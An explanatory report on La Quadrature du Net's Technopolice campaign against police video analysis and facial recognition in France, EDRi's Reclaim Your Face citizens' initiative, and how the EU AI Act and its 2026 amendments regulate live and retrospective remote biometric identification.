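# Technopolice and the European campaigns against biometric mass surveillance

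## What is Technopolice, and how is La Quadrature du Net tied to European Digital Rights?

Technopolice is a French campaign against police surveillance technology, especially software that automatically analyses street camera footage. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association in Paris, started it in September 2019. The association also belongs to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of more than 50 organisations. EDRi led the European campaign Reclaim Your Face and lobbied over the biometric rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024. Technopolice began before Reclaim Your Face, not as its French branch, and has wider targets. Its organisers spend most of their time on French towns, ministries and courts.

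Half a dozen activists founded La Quadrature du Net in 2008, and one of their first fights was against the HADOPI law on illegal downloading. The group puts its yearly budget at 400,000 to 450,000 euros, with almost 60% coming from individual donors and the rest from foundations. It had 18 members and nine employees at the end of 2025, according to its annual activity report, *Bilan moral et d’activités 2025*.

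Technopolice began with a manifesto backed by dozens of human rights organisations. The French text, *Résister à la surveillance totale de nos villes et de nos vies* (Technopolice, 2019), lists Toulouse, Valenciennes, Strasbourg and Paris as places trying out "intelligent" video surveillance that can recognise faces or detect behaviour judged abnormal. The same sentence in the English version (Technopolice, 2019) mentions only facial recognition. The omission is small, but much of the later European argument depends on the difference between those two functions. The campaigners also object to microphones that alert the police to suspicious noise in Saint-Étienne, and to Thales and Engie's "Safe City" projects in Marseille and Nice. They close with a call for resistance "in France and beyond".

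### How the campaign works

The campaign first had to find out what surveillance tools police forces and town halls were using. Volunteers walk through a district together and map its cameras, which they call a *cartopartie*. By the end of 2022 the campaign had documented automated video analysis in Nîmes, Marseille and Suresnes and on the Paris transport network, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Bilan d'activités 2022*. Campaigners also request documents from public bodies, as anyone may under French law, and sometimes end up in court over them. In August 2021 the association filed a suit in Grenoble over the user manual of BriefCam, a video-analysis program that many French towns use. These requests are slow, and in 2025 La Quadrature du Net was still complaining about how hard it was to get results from them, in that case from welfare agencies.

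The lawsuits have had mixed results. In April 2020 the police began flying drones to enforce the Covid lockdown. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, twice suspended the flights after suits by La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH, the French human rights league), according to a timeline by Amnesty International France (2025). But in January 2022 the Constitutional Council upheld a new law that let the national police fly drones. The same year the Conseil d'État dismissed La Quadrature du Net's challenge to facial recognition in the TAJ, a national police file on criminal cases. La Quadrature du Net says the police were using facial recognition more than a thousand times a day.

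In September 2022 the Marseille group also campaigned publicly, holding a three-day festival of films and debates with guests from the Serbian SHARE Foundation and Technopolice Belgium. At the festival, La Quadrature du Net filed a collective complaint from 15,248 people against the interior minister with the CNIL, the French data protection authority (La Quadrature du Net, *15248 people file a complaint against the Technopolice*, 2022). The complainants wanted a ban on surveillance cameras, facial recognition and massive police databases. This went much further than anything the European campaign asked for, because it would also ban cameras without analysis software.

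### Analysing a scene and recognising a face

Algorithmic video surveillance (AVS, or VSA in French) is software that analyses camera footage to detect objects, events or behaviour. For example, if it is set to detect people who stay in one place, it marks the outline of a man begging outside a railway station on the screen and alerts an operator. It can do this without identifying him. Facial recognition software, by contrast, measures his face, converts the measurements into a numerical template and compares it with others in a database. If it finds a match, the operator gets a name.

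The police can send a patrol in either case, so La Quadrature du Net treats the first system as a threat in its own right. It argues that AVS leads to systematic policing of behaviour such as begging, loitering and standing about in groups. The software's promoters present it as a more effective form of surveillance. The association replies that nobody has ever shown even ordinary video surveillance to be effective.

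European law calls the more worrying uses of the second system remote biometric identification (RBI), which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The AI Act treats "real-time" RBI, where the comparison happens as the camera captures the images, differently from "retrospective" RBI, where the police run it later on recordings. "Biometric mass surveillance" is the campaigners' own term for the indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of biometric technology in public spaces. *Reclaim Your Face*, a page by AlgorithmWatch, a German partner in the coalition, gives automated face recognition in public spaces as the standard example.

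Whether these rules cover AVS depends on what counts as biometric data. Broadly, such data are personal data that technical processing draws from a person's body or behaviour. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires that the data allow or confirm the unique identification of a person, a condition that the AI Act's definition omits. In 2022 La Quadrature du Net argued that AVS processes biometric data, that the law therefore permits it only when absolutely necessary, that no one ever demonstrates such necessity, and that every existing system was illegal. The first claim is the weak one, because software that detects a seated figure without identifying anyone does not obviously process data that single a person out. The CNIL was also trying to set limits for AVS at the time, which suggests that it did not consider AVS plainly forbidden.

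### The school gates in Marseille and Nice

The association's best-known early win concerned facial recognition, where it had a much stronger legal case. On 14 December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur voted to test facial recognition gates at two lycées (upper secondary schools), Ampère in Marseille and Les Eucalyptus in Nice. The American company Cisco was to pay for the whole trial, and the region planned to extend the gates to all its lycées, according to LDH's *Le surveillant général Muselier perd la face* (2020). The left-wing deputy Jean-Luc Mélenchon put the number of pupil volunteers at about a hundred in a written question to the interior minister, *Caméras biométriques dans des lycées de la région PACA*.

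The plan had two parts. The gates would compare the faces of enrolled pupils with stored ones, and a second function would follow the path of anyone on the premises, including occasional visitors whom the system could not name. So a single installation combined facial recognition with a form of AVS. (It was not a clear case of RBI, since a pupil who signs up and walks to a gate is taking an active part.)

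La Quadrature du Net, the LDH, a parents' federation and a teachers' union sued in February 2019. The administrative court in Marseille gave judgment on 27 February 2020, in Tribunal administratif de Marseille's *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2020), and annulled the decision to launch the trial. It had three reasons:

- The region lacked the power to decide. French law makes regions responsible for the buildings, catering and upkeep of lycées and leaves the supervision of pupils to the head teachers.
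- The region had relied on the pupils' consent, which under the GDPR must be free and informed. It planned to collect that consent through a signature on a form. Pupils are under the authority of the school, and the court found that a form alone was not a sufficient guarantee.
- Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. The region wanted to help staff at the door, speed up checks, stop people using others' identities and detect unwanted movements. It had neither argued that these aims amounted to a public interest nor shown that badges, with video surveillance if need be, would do the job badly.

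The ruling was narrower than the winners' account of it. La Quadrature du Net's *First Success Against Facial Recognition in France* told English readers that pupils' consent "cannot" be freely given and that the court had found facial recognition disproportionate for controlling access to schools. The judges held that this region had not provided enough safeguards and had not shown that facial recognition was necessary. Another region with a stronger case might have got further, at least on those two points.

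The court also did not shut down a working system. *First Ever Decision of a French Court Applying GDPR to Facial Recognition*, an academic analysis from Grenoble, reports that the gates were in use from February 2019. But the region told the court that the trial had never started because the CNIL had not authorised it, and argued that the case was therefore pointless. The judges accepted that the trial had not started, but ruled that the case still mattered because the council had never withdrawn its decision. The CNIL therefore did much of the practical work of stopping the gates. In October 2019 it had published its view that badge checks could achieve the same goals less intrusively. The politicians behind the project were furious. Christian Estrosi, the mayor of Nice, called the authority "a State within the State" and asked the prime minister to cut back its powers.

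The case over two school entrances was of interest abroad because the court applied the GDPR, which is the same text in every member state. A lawyer in Athens or Prague could borrow the reasoning on consent and badges, although a French administrative court's rulings are not binding there. In AFP's *La justice interdit la reconnaissance faciale dans des lycées* (2020), the claimants' lawyer, Alexis Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, said that the ruling was, to his knowledge, the first of its kind in France. The association published an English summary the day after the judgment, and Statewatch, a civil liberties group and EDRi member, shared it with its readers in *First Success Against Facial Recognition in France*.

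Nine months later, Reclaim Your Face opened with a phase devoted to this kind of local and national challenge, according to EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021). The coalition's later letter to EU lawmakers listed school children, along with football fans and commuters, among the Europeans under biometric surveillance. The mention of school children may well refer to the French case, but the letter does not identify the schools.

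The corresponding legal challenge to AVS was much less successful. The Tribunal administratif de Marseille's *Ordonnance du 11 mars 2020* (2020) dealt with an urgent request by the same two associations to suspend the city of Marseille's "intelligent" video surveillance. A full suit followed in December 2021. The court rejected it, the association appealed in August 2023, and the case lapsed when the city's contract ran out before the appeal judges ruled.

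La Quadrature du Net reports a win against AVS in December 2024, when the administrative court in Grenoble annulled the decision of Moirans, a small town nearby, to use BriefCam. The town did not appeal. La Quadrature du Net lost a separate suit against the town's cameras themselves and has appealed to the appeal court in Lyon.

### From observer to member of EDRi

La Quadrature du Net has had ties to European Digital Rights (EDRi) since at least 2010, when EDRi (2010) listed its representative Jérémie Zimmermann among EDRi's observers, a looser status than membership. According to La Quadrature du Net's undated notice *La Quadrature joins EDRi as a member*, it was not a member then because EDRi admitted only organisations and it was still a de facto collective. It registered as an association in 2013 but remained an observer for years afterwards, which the notice calls "a historical anomaly".

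EDRi's review of the year, *2021* (2021), reports that the network welcomed La Quadrature du Net as a new member in April 2021. EDRi's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) confirms that this happened at that year's General Assembly, but says the association became a member "again". This is probably a slip, since neither the association's account nor the old list of observers points to an earlier membership.

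Twelve organisations from the network launched Reclaim Your Face on 12 November 2020, with national campaigns in France and other countries, according to EDRi's *10,000 people demand a ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2020). La Quadrature du Net was therefore still an observer when the European campaign began, and Technopolice had been running for fourteen months. A press release by Reclaim Your Face nevertheless names La Quadrature du Net as part of the coalition.

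EDRi membership mainly gave La Quadrature du Net formal power. Under the current rules in EDRi's *Our Network*, observers may join discussions of EDRi's political positions, receive its policy monitoring and have one seat on the mailing list. Members have an equal voice in those positions, vote at the General Assembly, can nominate someone for the board, vouch for newcomers and have three seats on the list. In return, they pay fees, help with campaigns as best they can and tell the Brussels office when they lobby the EU. The listed duties do not require members to adopt EDRi's positions as their own, and Technopolice remained La Quadrature du Net's own initiative. La Quadrature du Net described becoming a member as largely a continuation of years of joint work.

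### Who does what, and where

La Quadrature du Net is roughly responsible for the lawsuits, the local groups and the pressure on French lawmakers, while EDRi does the day-to-day work on EU legislation with the French association's information and support. This division is clearest in the association's report for 2022, when the AI Act was under negotiation. Its staff occasionally joined EDRi's weekly working group on biometrics, told the group what was happening in France, wrote it a paper on French facial recognition and AVS, and took part in one short lobbying session in Brussels. Otherwise they followed the AI Act through EDRi, by their own account without meeting members of the European Parliament themselves. In Paris they did their own lobbying. French parliamentarians heard them on facial recognition, on AVS and on the bill for the 2024 Olympics, which was to authorise a trial of AVS.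 They also forwarded more than 170 responses from the public to a CNIL consultation.

By 2025, La Quadrature du Net's links with EDRi had extended to other subjects. It helped organise EDRi's General Assembly in Paris that May, and it lists working groups on data retention, spyware, the digitalisation of essential services, and environmental justice. It lists none on biometrics, but says the list is far from complete. EDRi also joined La Quadrature du Net's coalition against the algorithm that French family benefit offices use to select people for checks.

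Technopolice has a local group in Brussels, with the same status as those in Marseille, Montpellier and Paris. La Quadrature du Net assigns it no role in lobbying the EU institutions. More groups were forming in 2025, in Grenoble, Brest, Lyon, Bordeaux and elsewhere. The association wants all the groups to operate independently, and it planned a working weekend in early 2026 to start building an autonomous network.

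Lack of money is one reason to expect less from the central association. It ended 2025 with a deficit of just under 50,000 euros. Donations were flat, and it had lost one of its oldest funders, the Open Society Foundations. The association and the foundations had already parted once, by mutual agreement, in 2022. The association let a fixed-term research post on ecology and digital technology lapse. Its researcher and campaigner on surveillance and artificial intelligence also left during the year, and the association had not yet decided whether it could afford a replacement.

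## What did the Reclaim Your Face citizens' initiative ask for, and what did it achieve?

Reclaim Your Face asked the European Commission to propose a law against biometric mass surveillance, and collected 78,092 of the one million signatures it needed. Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020) had already made this demand for EDRi in *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, published on 13 May 2020 while the Commission was consulting the public on how to regulate AI. They counted at least 15 European countries that had tried facial recognition or similar technology in public spaces in ways that lead to mass surveillance. They called on governments to stop this immediately, disclose the systems they already had and drop any planned laws that would authorise more. They asked the Commission to end research funding for such surveillance, take governments to court if necessary and introduce an "immediate and indefinite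 ban". Under their proposal, police could still make targeted, proportionate identity checks under clear laws.

The paper defines mass surveillance broadly, as any monitoring that does not target a specific individual, and covers software that detects as well as software that identifies, which would seem to include AVS. But it takes its definition of biometric data from the GDPR, so the legal status of software that identifies nobody was about as unclear under EDRi's proposal as under existing law.

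The paper thanks about a dozen organisations and individuals as "instrumental" in its research and drafting, including La Quadrature du Net, then an observer in the network. Its first case study is the Ampère lycée in Marseille, where La Quadrature du Net had won its case less than three months before.

EDRi and six other groups, including Homo Digitalis in Greece and the Hermes Center in Italy, announced the coalition's launch in November 2020. In the announcement, they listed "stopping the use of facial recognition technology in French schools" among their successes, though none of the seven had brought the French case.

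### The law the organisers wanted

A European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) can only ask the Commission to propose legislation, and the organisers' first text, submitted on 15 October 2020, asked for more than that. On 11 November, the day before the public launch, the Commission told them that it could not register the whole text because they also wanted a recommendation, infringement proceedings against member states and a research programme. They sent an amended version on 7 December, and the Commission registered it on 7 January 2021, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021 on the request for registration* (2021). Some of the demands of May 2020 survived only as "accompanying measures" in an annex, outside the registered petition. The Commission said that it might take some of these, such as guidance for member states, into account if it ever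 proposed a law. It did not mention the demand to end EU funding for research on the technology.

Registration meant only that the Commission considered the initiative legally admissible. It had not yet analysed the substance, according to EU Reporter's *European Citizens' Initiative*.

The initiative, published in full in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, asks for a law that prohibits "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted" uses of biometrics that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance. A station camera that compares every passer-by with a watchlist would be indiscriminate. The campaign's usual example of arbitrary targeting was the Italian city of Como, where it accused the authorities of aiming biometric surveillance at migrants. The ban would apply to both companies and public bodies. It would also cover trials, which matters because authorities often introduce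 the technology as an experiment, as the region had planned to do in Marseille and Nice.

The wording is less absolute than the slogan. It rules these systems out "insofar as they can lead to unnecessary or disproportionate interference" with people's rights, so a government could accept it and still insist that its own cameras were necessary and proportionate. The annex goes further and calls for EU law to prohibit biometric identification and profiling in public spaces, including online ones, on the grounds that they are inherently disproportionate. Its mention of profiling and its attack on software that claims to predict behaviour bring it closer to La Quadrature du Net's concerns about AVS, though it never mentions AVS by name.

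The organisers wanted a new law because they thought the exceptions to the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data were too wide. Companies and public bodies rely on consent, and the police work under a separate text, the Law Enforcement Directive, which allows biometric processing where it is strictly necessary and national or EU law provides for it. In 2021, 52 organisations gave two examples in a letter to the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, titled *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices*. Denmark had passed legislation that led to biometric surveillance of football crowds, and Turin had installed the same thing that campaigners had already got taken down in Como. Existing law could stop a system, but somebody had to complain each time. The Marseille judgment fits that pattern. But the campaign's best victories up to then had come under the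 existing rules, so it is hard to call those rules useless.

### Rules, signatures and the final count

The organisers opened the petition on 17 February 2021. They had twelve months to collect signatures from a million EU citizens of voting age, including a minimum number in each of at least seven countries, based on how many members of the European Parliament the country has. The Commission extended the deadline to 1 August 2022 because of the pandemic. Signing required personal details, which was awkward to ask of people worried about their personal data. National authorities must be able to verify every signature, so French citizens had to enter their full postal address and date of birth, and Italians the number of an identity document.

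If an initiative reaches the threshold and the national authorities confirm the signatures, the organisers submit it and the Commission must meet them. The Parliament also holds a public hearing, according to the French AI news site ActuIA. Biometric Update's *EU Citizens Initiative calls for ban on biometric mass surveillance systems* explains that the Commission then has six months to react. It must say in a formal communication why it is or is not acting, so a million signatures would have guaranteed the campaign a reasoned answer but not a law. In *Get involved in our campaign*, EDRi told signatories that it ran the petition "on behalf of the European Commission". This was misleading because the Commission, which had registered the petition and was to receive it, had no part in the campaign.

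The campaign began at about the pace needed to collect a million signatures in a year. Its home page showed 31,284 in late February 2021, after less than two weeks. Collection then slowed. The letter to Reynders gave a figure of over 43,500 on 1 April, and the organisers had almost 65,000 at the end of 2021 and 70,864 in early May 2022. More than half of the final total came in the first six weeks of a collection that ran for over seventeen months. Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* gives the final count as 78,092, or about 8% of the number needed. According to the campaign's *Privacy Policy*, the organisers sent no signatures to the Commission and later deleted the signatories' data.

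Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), which the organisers published on the initiative's last day, attributes the low signature count partly to the pandemic and partly to their own principles. By their count, only six of the 90 initiatives ever started had reached a million signatures, and all six had used targeted advertising on social media, which Reclaim Your Face refused to buy. The campaign also had little money for advertising, having declared just under 47,000 euros in funding up to August 2021, all but 2,000 of it from EDRi. Since most citizens' initiatives fall short, the low count is poor evidence that Europeans were indifferent, but it is no evidence of broad support either. The organisers often cited a survey in which 83% of Europeans opposed sharing their face data with the authorities, but people may answer a question about sharing data differently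 from one about police cameras in a station.

Germans gave almost 30,000 of the signatures, and the other 26 member states together account for roughly 48,000. The closing post does not include a French total, but it must be below 48,000, probably well below.

### Who were the 250,000?

La Quadrature du Net later wrote that the coalition had "united" more than 250,000 citizens, over three times the number who signed the initiative. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) gives a similar figure, crediting eighty organisations and a "quarter of a million people" with supporting the campaign's demand. EDRi was counting supporters, not all of whom signed the ECI. The campaign had over 5,000 signatures in November 2020, according to EPIC's *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020), and almost 13,000 people had joined by mid-January 2021, according to EDRi's *Looking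 for a New Years’ Resolution?* (2021). The official initiative opened for signatures only a month later.

EDRi does not break down the figure of a quarter of a million supporters. Even if it includes every ECI signatory, some 170,000 people must have expressed their support in another way, perhaps by signing other petitions or joining mailing lists. The figure cannot be the combined following of the member organisations, which the closing post had already put at over half a million in 2022. It is not a count of verified signatures and has no standing under the ECI rules.

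### What La Quadrature du Net contributed

The campaign's website lists La Quadrature du Net among the roughly 22 organisations that led the movement, ranking it above the "campaign partners", who included the LDH and Wikimedia France. Its most visible contribution was evidence, such as its complaint to the Conseil d'État about facial recognition in police files, which EDRi's newsletter reported in September 2020. When the petition opened, Reclaim Your Face's *New petition calls Europeans to unite for their future* cited French court cases over "high schools and protesters", and the home page mentioned illegal police drones that had monitored demonstrators and students. The drone example is only loosely relevant, since filming a march from the air does not in itself involve biometric data. The association also signed the letter to Reynders.

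People outside La Quadrature du Net did most of the remaining work. The initiative's two official representatives were Diego Naranjo, EDRi's head of policy, and Riccardo Coluccini, who was active in the Italian campaign. EDRi handled the signatories' data and paid nearly all the declared costs. EDRi's *Une ICE (Initiative citoyenne européenne) pour un avenir sans surveillance biométrique* (2021), a French version of the launch press release, is labelled "traduction bénévole" (volunteer translation) and does not credit La Quadrature du Net. The anti-globalisation group Attac France also hosted the text under the same title.

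The closing post describes national campaigns in Germany, Italy, Czechia, Greece, Serbia and Portugal, but none in France. It praises volunteers in Portugal, Italy, Germany, Czechia and Greece for collecting signatures on paper. It mentions a complaint to the French data protection authority about Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition, but names only noyb, Privacy International, the Hermes Center and Homo Digitalis as complainants. La Quadrature du Net seems to have supported the petition with its name and its court cases while putting its own effort into Technopolice.

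### Did the petition put a ban on the agenda?

The initiative failed under its own rules, and the Commission was never obliged to reply. The organisers say they used it to attract attention and succeeded in getting the subject "on the political agenda". Attracting attention was already the plan at the launch in November 2020, when EDRi's Ella Jakubowska told Politico that the aim was to put "a public voice" in front of leaders so that they could no longer ignore the issue (quoted in Statewatch's *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*).

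The main evidence for success is the Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021, which proposed to ban the police from using real-time remote biometric identification, with exceptions that the campaigners thought enormous. Reclaim Your Face's *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance* describes the draft as "a direct result" of work by organisations like itself. The order of events does not support so strong a claim. Two days after EDRi's call, Weiss (2020) reported that the EU had been considering a temporary ban on facial recognition in early 2020 but had dropped the idea from the final draft of its policy paper on AI. In November, before anyone had signed the citizens' initiative, the campaign's launch announcement said that the Commission was considering "all options", including a ban.

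The signatures may have influenced the Commission in the last two months before the draft appeared, but it was also under other pressure. Civil society groups had sent a joint appeal in January. On 8 March, 116 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, according to eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire*. They asked for something milder than the petition did, the "possibility" of banning AI applications that are incompatible with fundamental rights. By 1 April the 52 organisations were thanking the Commission for agreeing with the principle of a ban. Perhaps a year of lobbying had persuaded it, or perhaps the officials who had considered a ban in early 2020 had returned to the idea. The petition had only 43,500 of the million signatures it needed, so it is unlikely to have been decisive.

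Some of the organisers' other claims are even weaker. They count the EU data protection authorities' June 2021 call for a ban as one of their successes. But the petition's annex, which the organisers had written by January, quotes one of those authorities, the European Data Protection Supervisor, as already wanting to halt automated recognition in public spaces. The claim that this was the "most politically powerful ECI ever" comes from an unnamed insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. In 2021 EDRi itself acknowledged that some EU policymakers had dismissed the campaign's demands as unrealistic.

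The national victories are easier to trace, although the petition contributed little to them. Homo Digitalis complained to the Greek data protection authority about Clearview AI in May 2021, and in July 2022 the authority fined the company 20 million euros. In Karlsruhe, Germany, the authorities dropped a plan for software that would pick out conspicuous behaviour in the city centre, the kind of AVS that Technopolice fights in France, after the local Chaos Computer Club objected.

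The campaign has a better claim to have influenced the European Parliament. In October 2021 the Parliament adopted a resolution that called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance by law enforcement and, by Reclaim Your Face's account, on discriminatory predictive policing. The coalition had been writing to members about its petition since before the draft AI Act appeared. The four members it lists as supporters all came from the Greens and the Left, which were too small to pass the resolution without many votes from other groups. The resolution was narrower than the petition, which would also have bound private companies. It did not bind the Commission, but it showed the Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act what their colleagues wanted.

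## What did the campaigners want from the AI Act, and what does it say?

The campaigners wanted the AI Act to ban all live and retrospective remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces, no matter who used it. The Act bans only live identification by or for the police, and lets each member state make exceptions by law. It regulates retrospective identification instead of banning it, and those rules do not apply until December 2027.

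### The demand of May 2022

EDRi's paper *Prohibit all Remote Biometric Identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces* set out the demand in exact terms in May 2022, as proposed amendments to the Commission's draft. EDRi wrote it with six other groups, including Access Now and the Chaos Computer Club, and four more supported it. La Quadrature du Net, by then a member of EDRi, is not listed among the writers or the supporters.

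The groups defined a publicly accessible space as any place anyone can in theory enter, even for a fee, so the ban would have covered stations, stadiums and hospitals. They wanted it to cover online spaces too, and to stop companies selling systems meant for such uses. The ban would not have applied to phone unlocking or passport gates, which compare a person only with their own stored data. The groups also asked for a paragraph against services like Clearview AI and another to restrict the use of biometric databases.

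The campaigners' main argument was that a camera system used to find one person has to scan everyone. The Italian data protection authority had called this mass surveillance, even when the system quickly deletes the data of people not on the watchlist. EDRi added in *Remote biometric identification* (2023) that retrospective searches damage people's rights as much as live ones. With weeks of recordings, the police can work out whom a journalist met or who visited a clinic. EDRi would accept no exceptions to a ban because it thought even a narrow one would defeat it.

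In the Act's preamble, the lawmakers explain why they treated the two differently. Officers may go after someone within seconds of a live match, with little chance to check it. This is a fair concern about mistaken matches, but it does not address the journalist example, where the harm comes from a correct match.

### From the proposal to the law

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have banned RBI only when it was live and used for law enforcement, and even then with exceptions. A 2021 presentation in the register of the Council of the EU, where the governments sit, calls the list of prohibitions "deliberately narrow", to stay proportionate and not hinder innovation. EDRi thought the draft read more like a blueprint for biometric mass surveillance than a limit on it.

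According to EDRi, the position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022 weakened the ban further, although Germany and reportedly Austria dissented. On 14 June 2023, the Parliament instead backed a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. This was the closest any EU institution came to the coalition's demand on live identification.

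The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online's chronology. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The final rules on live RBI are much closer to the Commission's draft than to the Parliament's position. But the list of prohibitions did grow, as the scholarly study *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) points out. One addition bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or camera footage. That is Clearview AI's business, so the coalition got at least part of what it wanted on this issue.

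### When the police may search live

Article 5(1)(h) of the Act, in the final text published by the Council of the EU, prohibits "real-time" remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Identification after a short delay still counts as real-time, so the police cannot avoid the ban by holding the images back for a minute. The definition of publicly accessible spaces covers only physical places. EDRi objects that it also leaves out borders and migration detention centres.

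The police may search live only where this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to look for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify someone suspected of one of 16 kinds of crime, if the maximum sentence for it in that country is at least four years. The list includes terrorism, murder, rape, armed robbery, drug trafficking, sabotage and "environmental crime".

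The police can use these exceptions only if their member state passes a law allowing such searches, and a state may allow all three, some or none. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. For each use they need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which must limit the search in time, place and the people concerned. In an emergency they can start without authorisation, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete everything. They must also report each use to the data protection authority and to the authority that supervises the AI market. They may not take a decision that harms someone legally, such as an arrest, based only on the match.

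*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that lawmakers left the police very little leeway. It also warns that practice may differ considerably between countries, because each writes its own law and defines its own crimes.

Supermarkets and town halls acting on their own behalf fall outside this ban. EDRi argues that data protection law already forbids them all remote biometric identification, citing a passage in the Act's preamble, but that passage only records that national authorities have prohibited such uses. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's guidelines treat a private body that looks for criminals on its own behalf as the user of a high-risk system, and so subject to certain duties. The GDPR may well still prohibit this, but only case by case, which the coalition had hoped to avoid.

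### The same search a day later

Suppose a man robs a jeweller in Lyon at gunpoint. The police know who he is, have his photograph and expect him to pass through the main station on Tuesday.

If French police connect a station's cameras to facial recognition software and compare everyone who walks past with a photograph of a man suspected of armed robbery, Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act applies. Armed robbery is one of the crimes for which the Act lets member states permit live searches. But the search is illegal unless French law permits it for that crime, however dangerous the man is. Even with such a law, the police must have an impact assessment, registration and authorisation.

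On Wednesday they run Tuesday's recordings through the same software with the same photograph. The software scans the same faces, including those of thousands of people who have nothing to do with the robbery. But the search is now retrospective, so Article 26(10) applies instead of the ban. The police need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, and they have up to 48 hours to ask for it. Article 26(10) sets no list of crimes and no minimum sentence, so the police could run Wednesday's search even if the man had only snatched a phone, a crime for which Tuesday's search would be unlawful.

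The rules are looser still when the police do not know who the robber is and compare a clear picture of his face from the shop's camera with a police database to get a name. This may be the most common use, and it has the lightest control, because Article 26(10) requires no authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence.

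Article 26(10) bars the police from searching recordings in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a criminal case, a real threat of a crime or a particular missing person. It also requires them to document every use and report on their searches once a year. Again, a match alone cannot justify a decision against anyone. States may pass stricter laws.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The rules for Wednesday's search do not yet apply. Article 26(10) is in the part of the Act on "high-risk" systems, which was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes RBI. Lawmakers delayed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

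Some police forces may have even longer to comply. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the new date in December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The amendments also clarify that this grace period covers every copy of a model, including those sold later. A force that buys its first copy in 2028 can therefore benefit if the supplier sold the same unchanged product to someone else before December 2027.

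The omnibus added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. The article's biometric rules, including those on live RBI, are unchanged since 2024, as is the wording on retrospective searches. The delay therefore leaves the ban on live searches in force, while the controls on retrospective searches, which are more common, do not yet apply.

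### The exceptions France fought for

The governments negotiated behind closed doors, so for a long time the campaigners could only infer what each government had wanted. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) revealed much of this on 22 January 2025 in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. They work for Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists, and had analysed more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors.

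France's main concern was national security. The Commission's draft had exempted military uses. At a meeting on 18 November 2022, the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted it to cover any authority acting for national security. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. A source on the Parliament's side told the journalists that "this battle was one of the toughest and we lost it".

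The result is Article 2(3), which exempts AI systems from the whole Act, including its bans, when they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them. Maggiore and colleagues conclude that the police could now freely aim AI surveillance at a climate protest if they had national security concerns. The word "exclusively" makes that harder, since a camera network that also looks for robbers does not serve national security alone. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher in Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that the EU's Court of Justice interprets national security exceptions very restrictively and requires states to justify them. The governments also had a legal argument, because under the same article the Act does not affect member states' own powers over national security. Uses outside the Act are also left out of its registers and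 reports, so outsiders may never learn of them.

The second exception is to Article 5(1)(g), which bans systems that use people's biometric data to work out their race, their politics, their religion or philosophy, whether they belong to a trade union, or details of their sex life and orientation. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". On 24 November 2023, France had written to the Council that it was very important to be able to search for people who express a religious belief or political opinion, for instance by "the wearing of a badge or accessory". France limited this to people who are involved in violent extremism or pose a terrorist risk.

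Maggiore and colleagues read the final wording as allowing the police to use these systems. The clause is vague enough to support that reading, but the preamble illustrates the clause with a much milder example, sorting images by hair or eye colour, and a court would probably give that some weight. Software that looks for badges may also not be using biometric data, because a badge is not part of anyone's body.

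France did not get everything it wanted. In late November 2023 it joined Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary in asking for a longer list of crimes that would justify live searches. The final list has 16 entries. Lawmakers based it on the EU's list for the European arrest warrant, which has twice as many. Greece asked for prisons and border zones to be explicitly excluded and, judging by EDRi's complaint about borders, got at least part of this. Other governments resisted particular bans. Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia, for instance, did not want the ban on emotion recognition to extend to law enforcement.

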